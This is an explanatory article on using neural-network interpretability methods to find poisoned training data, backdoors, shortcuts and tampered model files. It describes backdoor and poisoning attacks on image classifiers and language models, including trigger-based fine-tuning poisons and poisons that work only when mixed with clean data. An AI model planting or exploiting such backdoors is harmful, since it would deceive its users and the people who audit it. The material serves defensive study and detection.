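# Using neural network interpretability to detect data and code security problems

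## What can go wrong in a model's data and code, and what do explanations compute?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic are the network's weights. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs fit a collection of examples. A large network has millions or billions of weights, and an engineer can read every line of the software around them and still not know why the network gave a particular answer.

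Tampering with a neural network is hard to spot. An auditor of ordinary software can look for malicious instructions in the program. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), a study from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, warns that people can essentially detect an attack on a neural network only from its wrong behaviour, which may itself be hard to notice. Interpretability researchers try to work out what goes on inside a network. Their explanation methods show what an output depends on, and security researchers have proposed using them to find corrupted data, leaks of private data and altered code.

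Information security has three traditional goals: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Availability means that a system works when its users need it. Explanations add the least there, because poisoned data that ruin a model's overall accuracy show up in ordinary tests. A neural network's behaviour comes partly from data and partly from a program, so integrity has two parts. *Data integrity* means that the training data and inputs are free of corruption and unauthorised change. *Code integrity* means that the software and weights are the intended ones, without faults or tampering. Weights count as code because they determine what the model does, as written instructions do in other programs. *Confidentiality* means that only authorised people can access private data and the model itself.

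In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note that machine learning researchers tend to say "privacy" where the rest of the security world says "confidentiality". Their taxonomy leaves out accidental flaws. An examiner, meaning the person or body that uses explanations to check a model, can hardly leave them out, because a careless label and a malicious one can have the same effect on the weights, and an explanation doesn't reveal anyone's motive.

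### Where failures enter

Many developers download or buy existing datasets instead of gathering all their own data. This gives attackers a chance to place harmful examples in the training data, an attack called *data poisoning*. Berghoff and colleagues illustrate it with traffic signs. The attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a yellow sticky note on them, labelled as speed limit signs. A network trained on the enlarged dataset still classifies plain stop and speed limit signs correctly, but it classifies a stop sign with a yellow note as a speed limit of 100. Hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular pattern is present is a *backdoor* (many authors say trojan), and the pattern, here the note, is the *trigger*.

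Altering a very small fraction of the training data can be enough to plant a backdoor. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve backdoors in an image classifier to test whether people could find them. Where the trigger was a small inserted picture, they altered 1 in every 3,000 training images. Inserting a smiley face then made the model classify 95.8% of validation photographs as "bullfrog", whatever they showed. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points. Somebody could notice a drop of that size by comparing the model with an untouched copy, but a person who downloads the finished model doesn't have one.

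Data can also go wrong without an attacker. Berghoff and colleagues cite datasets with up to 30% of labels wrong, and they describe a network that identifies yield signs by a text tag, "@yieldphoto", that appears on the training pictures. Such a tag is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the real task.

Once training starts, the code and the weights become targets too. An attacker who gets into the training environment, which may be rented in the cloud, can change the weights directly. An attacker can also insert a backdoor by retraining a finished model on crafted data, without having the original dataset. Vassilev and colleagues also name the source code as a target, for instance a random number generator or an open-source library that training software relies on. A model may therefore have a backdoor even if an examiner has checked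 its dataset and found it clean.

Most confidentiality problems also begin during training, even if nobody notices them until later. A network can store training examples in its weights in a recoverable form, which researchers call *memorisation*. If a hospital trains a prognosis model on patients' records, an outsider may be able to recover some of those records from the model. Vassilev and colleagues point out that cryptographic techniques can protect the records during training, but that an adversary who merely interacts with the trained model may still extract information about them.

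Testing before release often can't catch these faults, because developers usually test a model on examples set aside from the same source as the training data. The stop signs in the test set have no sticky notes on them, so the backdoor isn't triggered and the accuracy looks normal. A shortcut even helps the model score well, since the test pictures of yield signs carry the same tag as the training pictures.

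Developers share models as files on public sites such as Hugging Face, the best known, and these files can contain more than weights. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories there and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. Not every download is necessarily an infection, although the title refers to victims. The main campaign hid a Windows remote access trojan at the end of files in GGUF, a format for language models that people run on their own computers. This is a trojan in the older sense of malware. It plays no part in the network's computation, so no explanation of the model's outputs could reveal it, and a scan of the file is the right tool. The attackers then altered the chat template, a part of the file that the software applies to every prompt, so that the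 model would print the command that unpacks the malware. Because the template changes the network's input, an explanation could in principle trace its effect, provided that the examiner scores the whole text that reaches the network and not only what the user typed.

Once a model is in use, attackers can manipulate its inputs. An *adversarial example* is an input that has been changed, often too slightly for people to notice, to make the network give a wrong output. Vassilev and colleagues list known cases, including stop signs that a classifier mistook for speed limit signs. The result resembles that of the sticky note attack, but the attacker exploits a weakness left by ordinary training and doesn't have to change the training data or the weights. Attackers can also breach confidentiality at this stage. Just by sending queries, they may work out whether a certain person's record was in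 the training set, or reconstruct details of the model.

In *SoK*, a survey of explanation methods in computer security, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) observe that people apply these methods once a model is available. An examiner using them therefore sees a fault in data collection only through the resulting model.

### Scoring the parts of an input

The most common kind of explanation is an *attribution*, which gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines this formally. For a network f, an input x of n numbers, and a baseline input x′, an attribution is a list of n scores (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to f(x) relative to the baseline. The baseline represents the absence of any evidence; for images, it could be a black image. Software usually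 draws an image's scores as a heatmap over the picture, called a saliency map.

That definition leaves open how to compute the contributions, and the methods disagree. A model with four features is enough to show how. Let

f(x) = x₁ + 2·x₂ + 10·max(0, x₃ + x₄ − 1)

be the score for "speed limit", with every feature between 0 and 1. The features x₁ and x₂ are ordinary evidence, and x₃ and x₄ are the two halves of a sticky note. The function max(0, ·), which engineers call a ReLU, is a standard building block of real networks. With no note, the input (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 3. With one half of the note the score is still 3. With both halves, x₃ = x₄ = 1, it jumps to 13. That is the backdoor, and the complete note is its trigger.

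**The gradient** is the simplest candidate:

aᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

Entry i of the gradient measures how fast the score changes when xᵢ changes slightly. At (1, 1, 0, 0) the gradient is (1, 2, 0, 0), because x₃ + x₄ − 1 equals −1 there and stays negative under small changes, which keeps the last term at zero. A harmless model with the score x₁ + 2·x₂ has the same gradient at that point and the same output for every nearby input, so neither the gradient nor the nearby outputs can reveal the trigger. At (1, 1, 1, 1) the gradient is (1, 2, 10, 10), and the note stands out.

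**Occlusion** removes one feature at a time and records the drop in the score:

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to the baseline)

At (1, 1, 1, 1), deleting x₃ lowers the score from 13 to 3, so x₃ gets 10. Deleting x₄ does the same, so x₄ also gets 10. The other features get 1 and 2, which brings the total to 23, although the score is only 13. Both halves of the note are necessary, so occlusion credits each with the whole effect. Removing both together would give the correct figure of 10, but an examiner who does not know the trigger does not know which features to group. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) show the same dependence on grouping in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. They covered parts of a photograph with grey squares of various sizes, and the heatmap concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large.

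**Integrated gradients**, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, avoids the double counting. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With the baseline (0, 0, 0, 0) and the input (1, 1, 1, 1), every feature equals α at a fraction α of the way along the line, so x₃ + x₄ − 1 equals 2α − 1. This is negative for the first half of the line, where the gradient for x₃ is 0, and positive for the second half, where the gradient is 10. The average is 5, and x₄ gets 5 by the same calculation. The four scores are 1, 2, 5 and 5, which sum to 13. The scores always sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property known as completeness.

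**The Shapley value** comes from game theory, where it divides a joint profit among players. Write v(S) for the model's score when only the features in the set S are present. Then

aᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The fractions look forbidding, but the formula amounts to adding the features one by one in every possible order and averaging the change that feature i makes when its turn comes. In half of the orders x₃ comes before x₄ and adds nothing. In the other half it completes the trigger and adds 10. Its average is 5. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of the field, treats the Shapley value as a form of occlusion that covers many patterns of missing features and not just one feature at a time.

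| Method | Scores at (1, 1, 0, 0) | Sum (model's score: 3) | Scores at (1, 1, 1, 1) | Sum (model's score: 13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 2, 0, 0 | 3 | 1, 2, 10, 10 | 23 |
| Occlusion | 1, 2, 0, 0 | 3 | 1, 2, 10, 10 | 23 |
| Integrated gradients | 1, 2, 0, 0 | 3 | 1, 2, 5, 5 | 13 |
| Shapley value | 1, 2, 0, 0 | 3 | 1, 2, 5, 5 | 13 |

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree here only because the two halves of the note are equally strong. If one half is faded so that the input is (1, 1, 1, 0.5), the score is 8. Integrated gradients then gives x₃ and x₄ about 3.3 and 1.7, while the Shapley value gives them 2.5 each. Each method has a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, prove that among explanations that add up feature scores, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions, one of which is that the scores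 add up to the model's output. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that among methods that average gradients along a single path, only integrated gradients always treats interchangeable features alike. They concede that in a similar case, preferring one answer over the other seems somewhat subjective.

The ranking matters more than the total to an examiner who wants to locate a trigger, so occlusion's overcount does little harm. Undercounting is more dangerous. Suppose that either half of the note were enough, so that the last term of f were 10·min(1, x₃ + x₄). At (1, 1, 1, 1), deleting one half changes nothing because the other half is still enough, so occlusion gives both a score of zero. The gradient is also zero, because the term is already at its maximum. Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-variable version of this function to argue against plain gradients. Integrated gradients and the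 Shapley value still give each half 5.

No refinement will remove all such disagreements. Ancona and colleagues prove that, unless the model is linear, none of the methods they compare, which include occlusion and integrated gradients, can give scores that add up to the effect of removing every possible group of features. The original example shows why. Removing x₃ alone lowers the output by 10 points, as does removing x₄ alone or removing both, so no pair of scores can match all three effects.

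An examiner's choice of method also depends on computing time and access to the model. Occlusion and sampled versions of the Shapley value need only the model's outputs, so they work on a model behind a company's interface. The gradient and integrated gradients need the weights. Integrated gradients takes between 20 and 300 runs of the network, while occlusion takes one run for every feature. Ancona and colleagues cite a perturbation method that took hours on a single image. An exact Shapley calculation is infeasible for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, which has 10,000 features and 10,000! possible orders.

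Grad-CAM takes even less computation and is common in work on images. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed it for convolutional networks, whose layers produce grids of numbers ("feature maps") that keep the rough layout of the picture. The method computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map in the last convolutional layer. It averages each map's gradient over all positions to get a weight for that map, then multiplies each map by its weight and adds the results. It sets negative values to zero to keep only evidence in favour of the class. The resulting heatmap is coarse. In the networks the paper describes, it has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a block 16 pixels wide in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. For a trigger a few pixels across, the heatmap would at best highlight the block around it.

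Other explanations examine the training data or the model's internals instead of scoring the input. Data attribution scores each training example by how much it contributed to a given output. Influence functions are the classic way to compute these scores. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass along, to see whether the activations contain some piece of information. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the activations into many features, few of which are active at once, so that people can examine each feature separately.

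### Outputs in hand and behaviour nobody has seen

All four attribution methods find the sticky note at (1, 1, 1, 1) but miss it at (1, 1, 0, 0). The zeros they give the note there are correct, because each method explains an output that the examiner already has, and the note contributed nothing to that output. A better formula would not help. *SoK*, Noppel and Wressnegger's survey of attacks on explanations, includes this limit in its definition of the methods it studies, which explain "a single input at a time".

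Casper and colleagues stress that a tool that relies on a dataset cannot identify failures absent from that dataset. Finding a backdoor that has not yet fired can therefore mean constructing inputs from scratch and looking for ones that produce suspicious behaviour. Berghoff and colleagues calculate that even LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, has 2⁶²⁷² possible inputs. That is too many to try, so a search needs guidance, usually from the gradient. In the four-feature model, a search that starts at (1, 1, 0, 0) gets no guidance about the note, because the gradient for x₃ and x₄ is zero. A search that starts at (1, 1, 0.6, 0.6) finds a gradient of 10 for both and climbs to the trigger. Half of all possible values of x₃ and x₄ would work as a starting point in this toy case, but a real trigger can be one particular pattern among thousands of pixels.

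An examiner's access determines which of the two tasks they face. Someone with the poisoned training set already has the pictures of stop signs with yellow notes but doesn't know which pictures matter, and attribution may be enough to pick them out. Someone who has downloaded only the weights has no such pictures and must search for the trigger.

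## Can explanations find corrupted training data?

An examiner who has both the model and its training data can trace the model's behaviour back to the records behind it in two ways. The first is data attribution, which produces a ranked list of records to check. The second is to compute saliency maps for many inputs and sort them into groups, hoping that one group will show the model relying on something odd, such as a source tag in the corner of a photograph. The examiner then has to look up the records that contain that feature.

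### Ranking records by influence

The direct way to measure a record's contribution is to delete it, train the model again and compare the results. For a million records that takes a million training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the result from a single trained model instead, with a technique that statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s. The influence of a training record z on the loss at a test example t is

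I(z, t) = −∇L(t, θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the trained weights, and the loss L grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the weights, which determines the direction and size of the change that training on z makes to them. ∇L(t, θ) is the same gradient for the test example. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how strongly the whole training set constrains the weights. Multiplying by its inverse gives more influence to a record that moves the weights in a direction the other records constrain little. Deleting z changes the loss on t by about −I(z, t)/n, where n is the number of records.

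As a small example, take a model with one weight θ that outputs θ for every input and has a loss of ½(θ − y)² on a record with label y. Four records have the label 1, and a fifth has the label 6 because of a typing error. Training sets θ to the average, 2. H equals 1, and the gradient θ − y is 1 for each correct record and −4 for the wrong one. The influence of a record on its own loss is therefore −1 for each correct record and −16 for the wrong one. The estimated rise in the wrong record's loss when it is deleted from the training set is 16/5, or 3.2. Retraining without it gives θ = 1 and an actual rise of 4.5, so the estimate is too low, but the influence values still correctly rank the wrong record as having the largest effect on its own loss.

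Koh and Liang use this self-influence to find mislabelled records when there is no trusted test set. They flipped a random 10% of the labels in a training set of 4,147 emails, trained a spam filter on it, and simulated an inspector who checks the most influential emails first and corrects any flipped label. Over 40 repeats, this inspector repaired the dataset with fewer checks than one who went through the emails at random or in order of training loss.

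An examiner who has a particular wrong output can look for the training records that led to it. In another test, Koh and Liang trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. They first removed 20 of the 24 children from the data, so that 3 of the remaining 4 were readmitted, and the model then misclassified many children. Reading the weights didn't reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one that marks a patient as a child. Influence scores for one misclassified child did reveal it, because the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential records.

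Attackers can use the same mathematics. Koh and Liang used it to find the invisible changes to training images that would do the most damage. By altering one of 1,800 training images, they flipped the model's answer on 57% of the test images they targeted.

The formula assumes that training has reached the exact minimum of a bowl-shaped loss, which isn't true of neural networks. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between the predicted and actual effects of deleting a record, using a small image network (2,616 weights) that hadn't finished training.

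### Tracing a language model's bad answers

The formula does much worse in language models with billions of weights. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the gradient, because each record's effect is spread thinly over all the weights and the gradient's size depends heavily on the length of the answer. The paper's method, RepT, works with activations instead. For each training example, it joins two lists of numbers from one layer: the activations at the end of the prompt, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the start of the answer. This gradient describes how the model's internal state would have to change to produce that answer. RepT computes the same joined list for the bad output under investigation and ranks the training examples by how closely their lists point in the same direction as the output's list.

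Li and colleagues planted bad examples in the fine-tuning data (the smaller dataset used to adapt a finished model) of three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. If there were N bad examples, the table shows the percentage of the top N places in each ranking that they filled, so a perfect method would score 100%. LESS is an earlier method that compares compressed gradients.

| Planted examples | Share of the data | RepT | LESS | Influence function |
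|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5% | 96.6–99.2% | 24.0–29.2% | 10.0–23.1% |
| Backdoor with the trigger "TY" | 5% | 99.7–99.9% | 4.9–7.7% | 4.2–5.8% |
| "Na" as the symbol for silver | 10% | 93.9–98.0% | 17.7–22.8% | 34.7–43.4% |
| Korea in place of Canada | 10% | 88.2–92.0% | 21.5–25.5% | 27.6–38.9% |

The older methods did little better on the backdoor than picking records at random. RepT ranked the harmful examples in 22 minutes on a 7-billion-weight model, while the influence function took 20 hours. On a 70-billion-weight model, 98.5% of RepT's top 100 examples were harmful.

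The test conditions were favourable, though, because every poisoned prompt contained the same trigger and the examiner had already seen an output that the trigger caused. RepT also measures resemblance and doesn't estimate how the model would behave if it had been trained without a given record. It could therefore rank a harmless example high because it resembles the bad output, and miss a harmful example that looks nothing like it.

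Methods that do estimate a record's effect may find records whose influence the examiner does not understand. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, retrained models similar to GPT-2 on controlled selections of data to check three versions of the influence function. The influential examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the linguistic pattern or fact in question. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that influence scores could identify fine-tuning examples that made a model more or less misaligned. Filtering by influence worked better than filtering by how wrong and assertive the examples were, but the researchers found no convincing explanation of what distinguished the influential examples. An examiner who expects corrupted records to look suspicious could easily dismiss such examples.

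It may be safer to use influence to shortlist suspect records. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a defence for models that summarise text. The defence averages each record's influence over 1,000 clean documents and passes the highest-ranked records to a second filter, which examines their meaning. This relies on poisoned records having unusually high influence individually.

### Starting from a few verified records

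Sometimes an examiner has no bad output to trace but has confirmed that a few records are poisoned. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, start from there. They leave the suspect model out of it and train a separate network, on a different set of images, to place similar pictures close together. Each unchecked image then gets the score

g = Σⱼ exp(τ · simⱼ) · gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ · simⱼ)

where simⱼ is its similarity to verified image j, gⱼ is 1 if that image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ sets how much the closest matches dominate. The score is a weighted vote, and the method discards any image that reaches 0.5.

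Han and colleagues used 22 verified images, 2 of them poisoned and 20 clean, to search 50,000 training images for 500 poisoned ones. The poisoned images had correct labels, but their pixels had been slightly changed to make the trained model misclassify one chosen picture. On average the method found at least 480 of the 500 in every setting, and with the flagged images removed, the attacks succeeded in at most 5% of trials. Between 35% and 51% of the removed images were clean, but these made up less than 2% of the dataset. By contrast, EPIC, a defence that needs no verified examples, discarded about 40% of the dataset against one of the attacks.

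Results were weaker in other tests. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, the method found 126 of 250 poisons. Against four backdoor attacks, it reduced the success rate from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. The method also needs two known poisons to start from, and these may be hard to find. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisons of this kind. They also warn that an attacker could make the poisons less alike, but they did not test this.

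### Finding the wrong value inside a record

A single entry can make a record suspect. Cai's 2020 University of Georgia dissertation, *Towards Trustworthy Application of Machine Learning*, describes an engineer who screens Android apps with a classifier. A bug in the data preparation script omits one permission that a malicious app requests, and the classifier passes the app with full confidence. SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for estimating Shapley values, ranks the faulty entry only fifth. That ranking may be correct, because SHAP measures how much each value contributed to the output, and correct values can contribute more than a wrong one.

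Cai's method looks for the value that would put the answer right:

1. Find the three records most similar to the faulty one among those that the model assigns to the correct class, and average them.
2. Make one copy of the faulty record for each attribute, replacing that attribute with its average value.
3. Run the model on every copy. An attribute scores the model's confidence if the copy gets the correct class, and minus the confidence if it doesn't.
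4. Rank the attributes by score.

This method is occlusion with a better baseline, because it takes replacement values from similar records instead of using a blank. Across ten datasets and five types of model, it ranked the faulty attribute first in 91.4% of cases on average and in the top three in 95.8%. The weakest results included 73.4% for a decision tree on back pain data.

These errors were in inputs to a trained model, and Cai assumes that the model is sound, that only one attribute is wrong and that the user knows the correct class. The method can therefore help trace a fault in the software that collects data. But if the same fault had already corrupted the training records, the model could have learned from the wrong values, and users could no longer rely on its answers to find the correct ones.

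### Grouping saliency maps

Shortcuts need a different approach because every individual record may be correct. For example, horse photographs can all have the correct label and still create a shortcut if many of them have a photographer's tag in the corner and other photographs don't.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) looked for such patterns in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Their method, spectral relevance analysis, computes a heatmap for every picture in one class and shrinks the heatmaps to a common size. It then builds a table W of similarities, in which entry wᵢⱼ is large if heatmaps i and j are alike. If D is the diagonal matrix of the row sums of W, the eigenvalues of D − W indicate how many groups the heatmaps form.

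If four heatmaps highlight the animal, two highlight the bottom corner, and the similarity between the two groups is zero, then D − W has exactly two zero eigenvalues, one for each group. Real heatmaps overlap, so the examiner looks for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump to larger values. A standard clustering algorithm then assigns each heatmap to a group, and the examiner views a few from each. In a widely used set of photographs, one such group revealed that an image classifier was recognising horses by a source tag.

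The examiner doesn't have to suspect the tag beforehand, and viewing a few heatmaps per group takes far less time than viewing thousands. But the pictures examined must contain the shortcut, and the heatmaps must show it in a form people recognise. Tags in varying positions may not form a group, because the method compares heatmaps point by point.

### Shortcuts that the examiner does not suspect

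Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, cite the work on horses as one of several encouraging demonstrations, but also cite studies in which practitioners struggled to find shortcuts with explanations. To resolve the conflict, they built models with known shortcuts. They added a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class, in tasks that used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding it to pictures from other classes made the model assign more than 85% of them to the chosen class. For a normal model, the figure had to be under 10%.

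They then compared heatmaps from four attribution methods, using a similarity score on which they read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak and above 0.75 as high. For the tag on hand X-rays, the results were as follows:

- On X-rays with the tag, heatmaps from the shortcut models matched an ideal map of the tag with scores of 0.65 to 0.81. An examiner who suspects the tag can confirm it.
- On X-rays without the tag, heatmaps from shortcut models and normal models matched each other with scores of 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for the fourth.
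- On X-rays with the tag, heatmaps from normal models, which ignore it, still matched the ideal map of the tag with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. These are false alarms.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps give no clear warning of an unsuspected shortcut. On their own scale, the second result looks milder than this conclusion suggests, because scores below 0.4 mean that the heatmaps did differ. But in practice an examiner has no normal model to compare the suspect one with. No method reliably revealed the blur, even when the examiner knew to look for it.

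They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. For models that relied on a shortcut, people who saw only the predictions gave a median rating of 4. Explanations lowered this only to 3, the middle of the scale, among people who hadn't been told about possible shortcuts. Among those who had been told, only TCAV produced a lower median, of 2. TCAV measures how far an output depends on a concept that the user defines in advance.

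Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), arguing that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. In their test, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for a known shortcut, where a perfect heatmap scores 1. They replaced the human examiner with a classifier. For each shortcut, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the classifier to tell the two sets apart using explanations from 70 models in each, then tested it on the rest. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. With heatmaps from integrated gradients, the classifier reached 72% to 83% on one set of simple shapes and 99% to 100% on another. On the second set, it was at least 98% accurate even for pictures that did not contain the shortcut and came from unrelated classes, where people can see nothing wrong in the heatmap.

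So heatmaps can contain evidence of a shortcut even when people can't see it. But the classifier had learned from 70 models with the same shortcut, so this was not a test of detecting an unknown one. An examiner could repeat the procedure for a list of plausible shortcuts, but would have to train many models for each. The finding of Adebayo and colleagues still holds for shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

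### Records that act together

Scoring records one at a time works less well when several records share the same error, and better formulas only partly fix this. Suppose two of the five labels in the one-weight model above, rather than just one, are 6. The average is now 3, and self-influence is −9 for the wrong records and −4 for the correct ones. The gap has shrunk from sixteenfold to about twofold because each wrong record pulls the average toward the other. With three wrong labels out of five, the correct records would look like the errors.

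Adding up individual scores also underestimates a group's effect. With two wrong labels, the formula predicts that deleting both will move θ by 1.2, but θ moves by 2. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) derives a more exact formula for groups, which came closer to the true effects in linear models. The examiner still has to decide which of the many possible groups to score.

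*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a more difficult case, in which poisoned records took effect only when mixed with clean ones. A language model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered Michael in German. Another copy was fine-tuned on the same lists plus 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the instruction. It answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered other users in German. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps did not produce this effect.

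Adding clean training data also made poisoned data more effective in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The poisoned data was 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label 7. After training on these and on correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network read 9.8% of patched test pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as a 7. When the training data also included 9,000 clean pictures of the digits 0 to 4, the network read 60.5% of those test pictures as a 7.

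Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean records settle an ambiguity. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, and training links the German to the task, which is the more prominent of the two. Clean lists show the task without any German, which leaves the name as the explanation. In their simplified model, the strength of the backdoor is

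L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

where nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean records, and q, between 0 and 1, is how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how much the original model resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, 5,000 poisoned records give L = 0.03 on their own and 0.76 with 100,000 clean ones.

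An auditor who tests a supplier's data by fine-tuning a model on it alone could therefore approve a batch that becomes dangerous in the final mixture. Scoring every record within the mixture is better but not always enough. With 5,000 poisoned and 1,000 clean records, the formula implies that adding a clean record strengthens the backdoor about 23 times as much as adding a poisoned one, so an examiner who ranked records by their effect would flag the clean ones. With 100,000 clean records, the poisoned ones would rank first.

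Clarke and colleagues used small models and data made for the experiments, and their formula doesn't explain why enough poisoned data sometimes works without any clean data. Their results do suggest a remedy that doesn't require finding the poisoned records. When they removed the names from all the prompts, the share of German answers fell to 0% in each of the nine settings they tried. Developers who combine data from several sources could likewise remove templates and tags that identify the source before they train a model, although Clarke and colleagues haven't tested this defence.

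## Can attribution show which part of an input took control?

An examiner without the training data may still have the input that made the model misbehave, such as a photograph of a stop sign that a classifier labeled as a speed limit sign. If a trigger caused the error, it is somewhere in that photograph, and an attribution heatmap may show where. But every output has a most influential region, which in an ordinary photograph of a horse is usually the horse, so the examiner needs a further test to tell a trigger from normal evidence.

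### Pasting the region onto other images

Attackers usually want a trigger that works on any picture. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, turned this into a test: cut the influential region out of the suspicious image, paste it onto other images and see whether it takes them over too. For the stop sign, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on the whole image to get its output, "speed limit". Then split the image into segments, run the model on each one, and keep the two other classes that it assigns most confidently, for instance "stop sign".
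2. Compute a Grad-CAM heatmap for "speed limit" and keep the pixels above 15% of its maximum. Do the same for the other two classes and subtract their regions from the first, which removes parts of the picture that are evidence for a real object.
3. Paste the remaining region onto 100 clean images and count how many of them the model now classifies as "speed limit".
4. Fill the region with random noise, paste that onto the same images, and record the model's average confidence.
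5. Compare both numbers with the values for clean images. SentiNet fits a curve to the clean values and treats an image that falls too far beyond it as an attack.

Step 4 is a control, needed because a large patch can change the output just by covering the object underneath, whatever the patch shows. Noise of the same size would also cover the object, and the model's confidence would drop. A trigger changes the output on most images, but noise in its place leaves the model confident. The curve comes only from clean images, so the examiner doesn't need examples of attacks.

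Chou and colleagues tested the method on a trigger planted by editing a network's weights, a backdoor created by poisoned data, and adversarial patches, which are stickers that fool an unaltered network.

| Model | Attack | Attacks detected | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Trigger planted in the weights | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Road sign detector | Yellow flower on stop signs | 85.0% | 13.1% |
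| General image classifier | Adversarial patch | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| General image classifier | Printed patch, filmed beside a banana | 93.7% | 9.8% |

The road sign detector did worst, with a false alarm on about one clean stop sign in eight. Chou and colleagues attribute this to its coarse heatmap, which has 12 by 12 cells rather than the face network's 16 by 16. With larger cells, the region includes parts of the sign around the flower, and those parts affect the output when SentiNet pastes the region onto another picture. They estimated that each check would take about 2.5 seconds, mostly to split the image into segments.

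### Removing the region

A self-driving car can't wait that long, and it can't refuse to classify a road sign because the picture looks suspicious. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) repairs every image before classification, whether or not it contains a trigger. It computes a Grad-CAM heatmap, covers the most influential region with a grey box, and uses a second network to fill in the box. Leaving the box grey would lower accuracy by as much as 10%.

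The second network learns to fill grey boxes placed at random in unlabelled pictures. The aim is to fill them so well that two other networks, one checking the whole picture and one the filled patch, can't distinguish the result from a real photograph. The defender must also choose how much of the heatmap to remove. Doan and colleagues set this once for each task, removing as much as they could while keeping the loss of accuracy on clean images below 2%.

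On four datasets of objects, road signs and faces, the attacks succeeded every time without the defence and in at most 0.25% of cases with it. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1.7 percentage points. The defence was less effective against a trigger that worked only on certain people's faces, cutting the success rate from 98% to 15%. SentiNet's pasting test would probably also be less reliable against such a trigger, because most of the 100 test images would show people on whom the trigger has no effect.

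### Newer defences

Both methods now serve mainly as points of comparison. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) warns against relying on patch-finding methods alone, and recommends using them alongside other defences and inspecting the models they flag more deeply. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes two defences that don't need a heatmap. STRIP disturbs the input repeatedly and checks whether the output stays suspiciously constant. TeCo applies common corruptions to the image, because the model's responses to them are less consistent for poisoned images than for clean ones.

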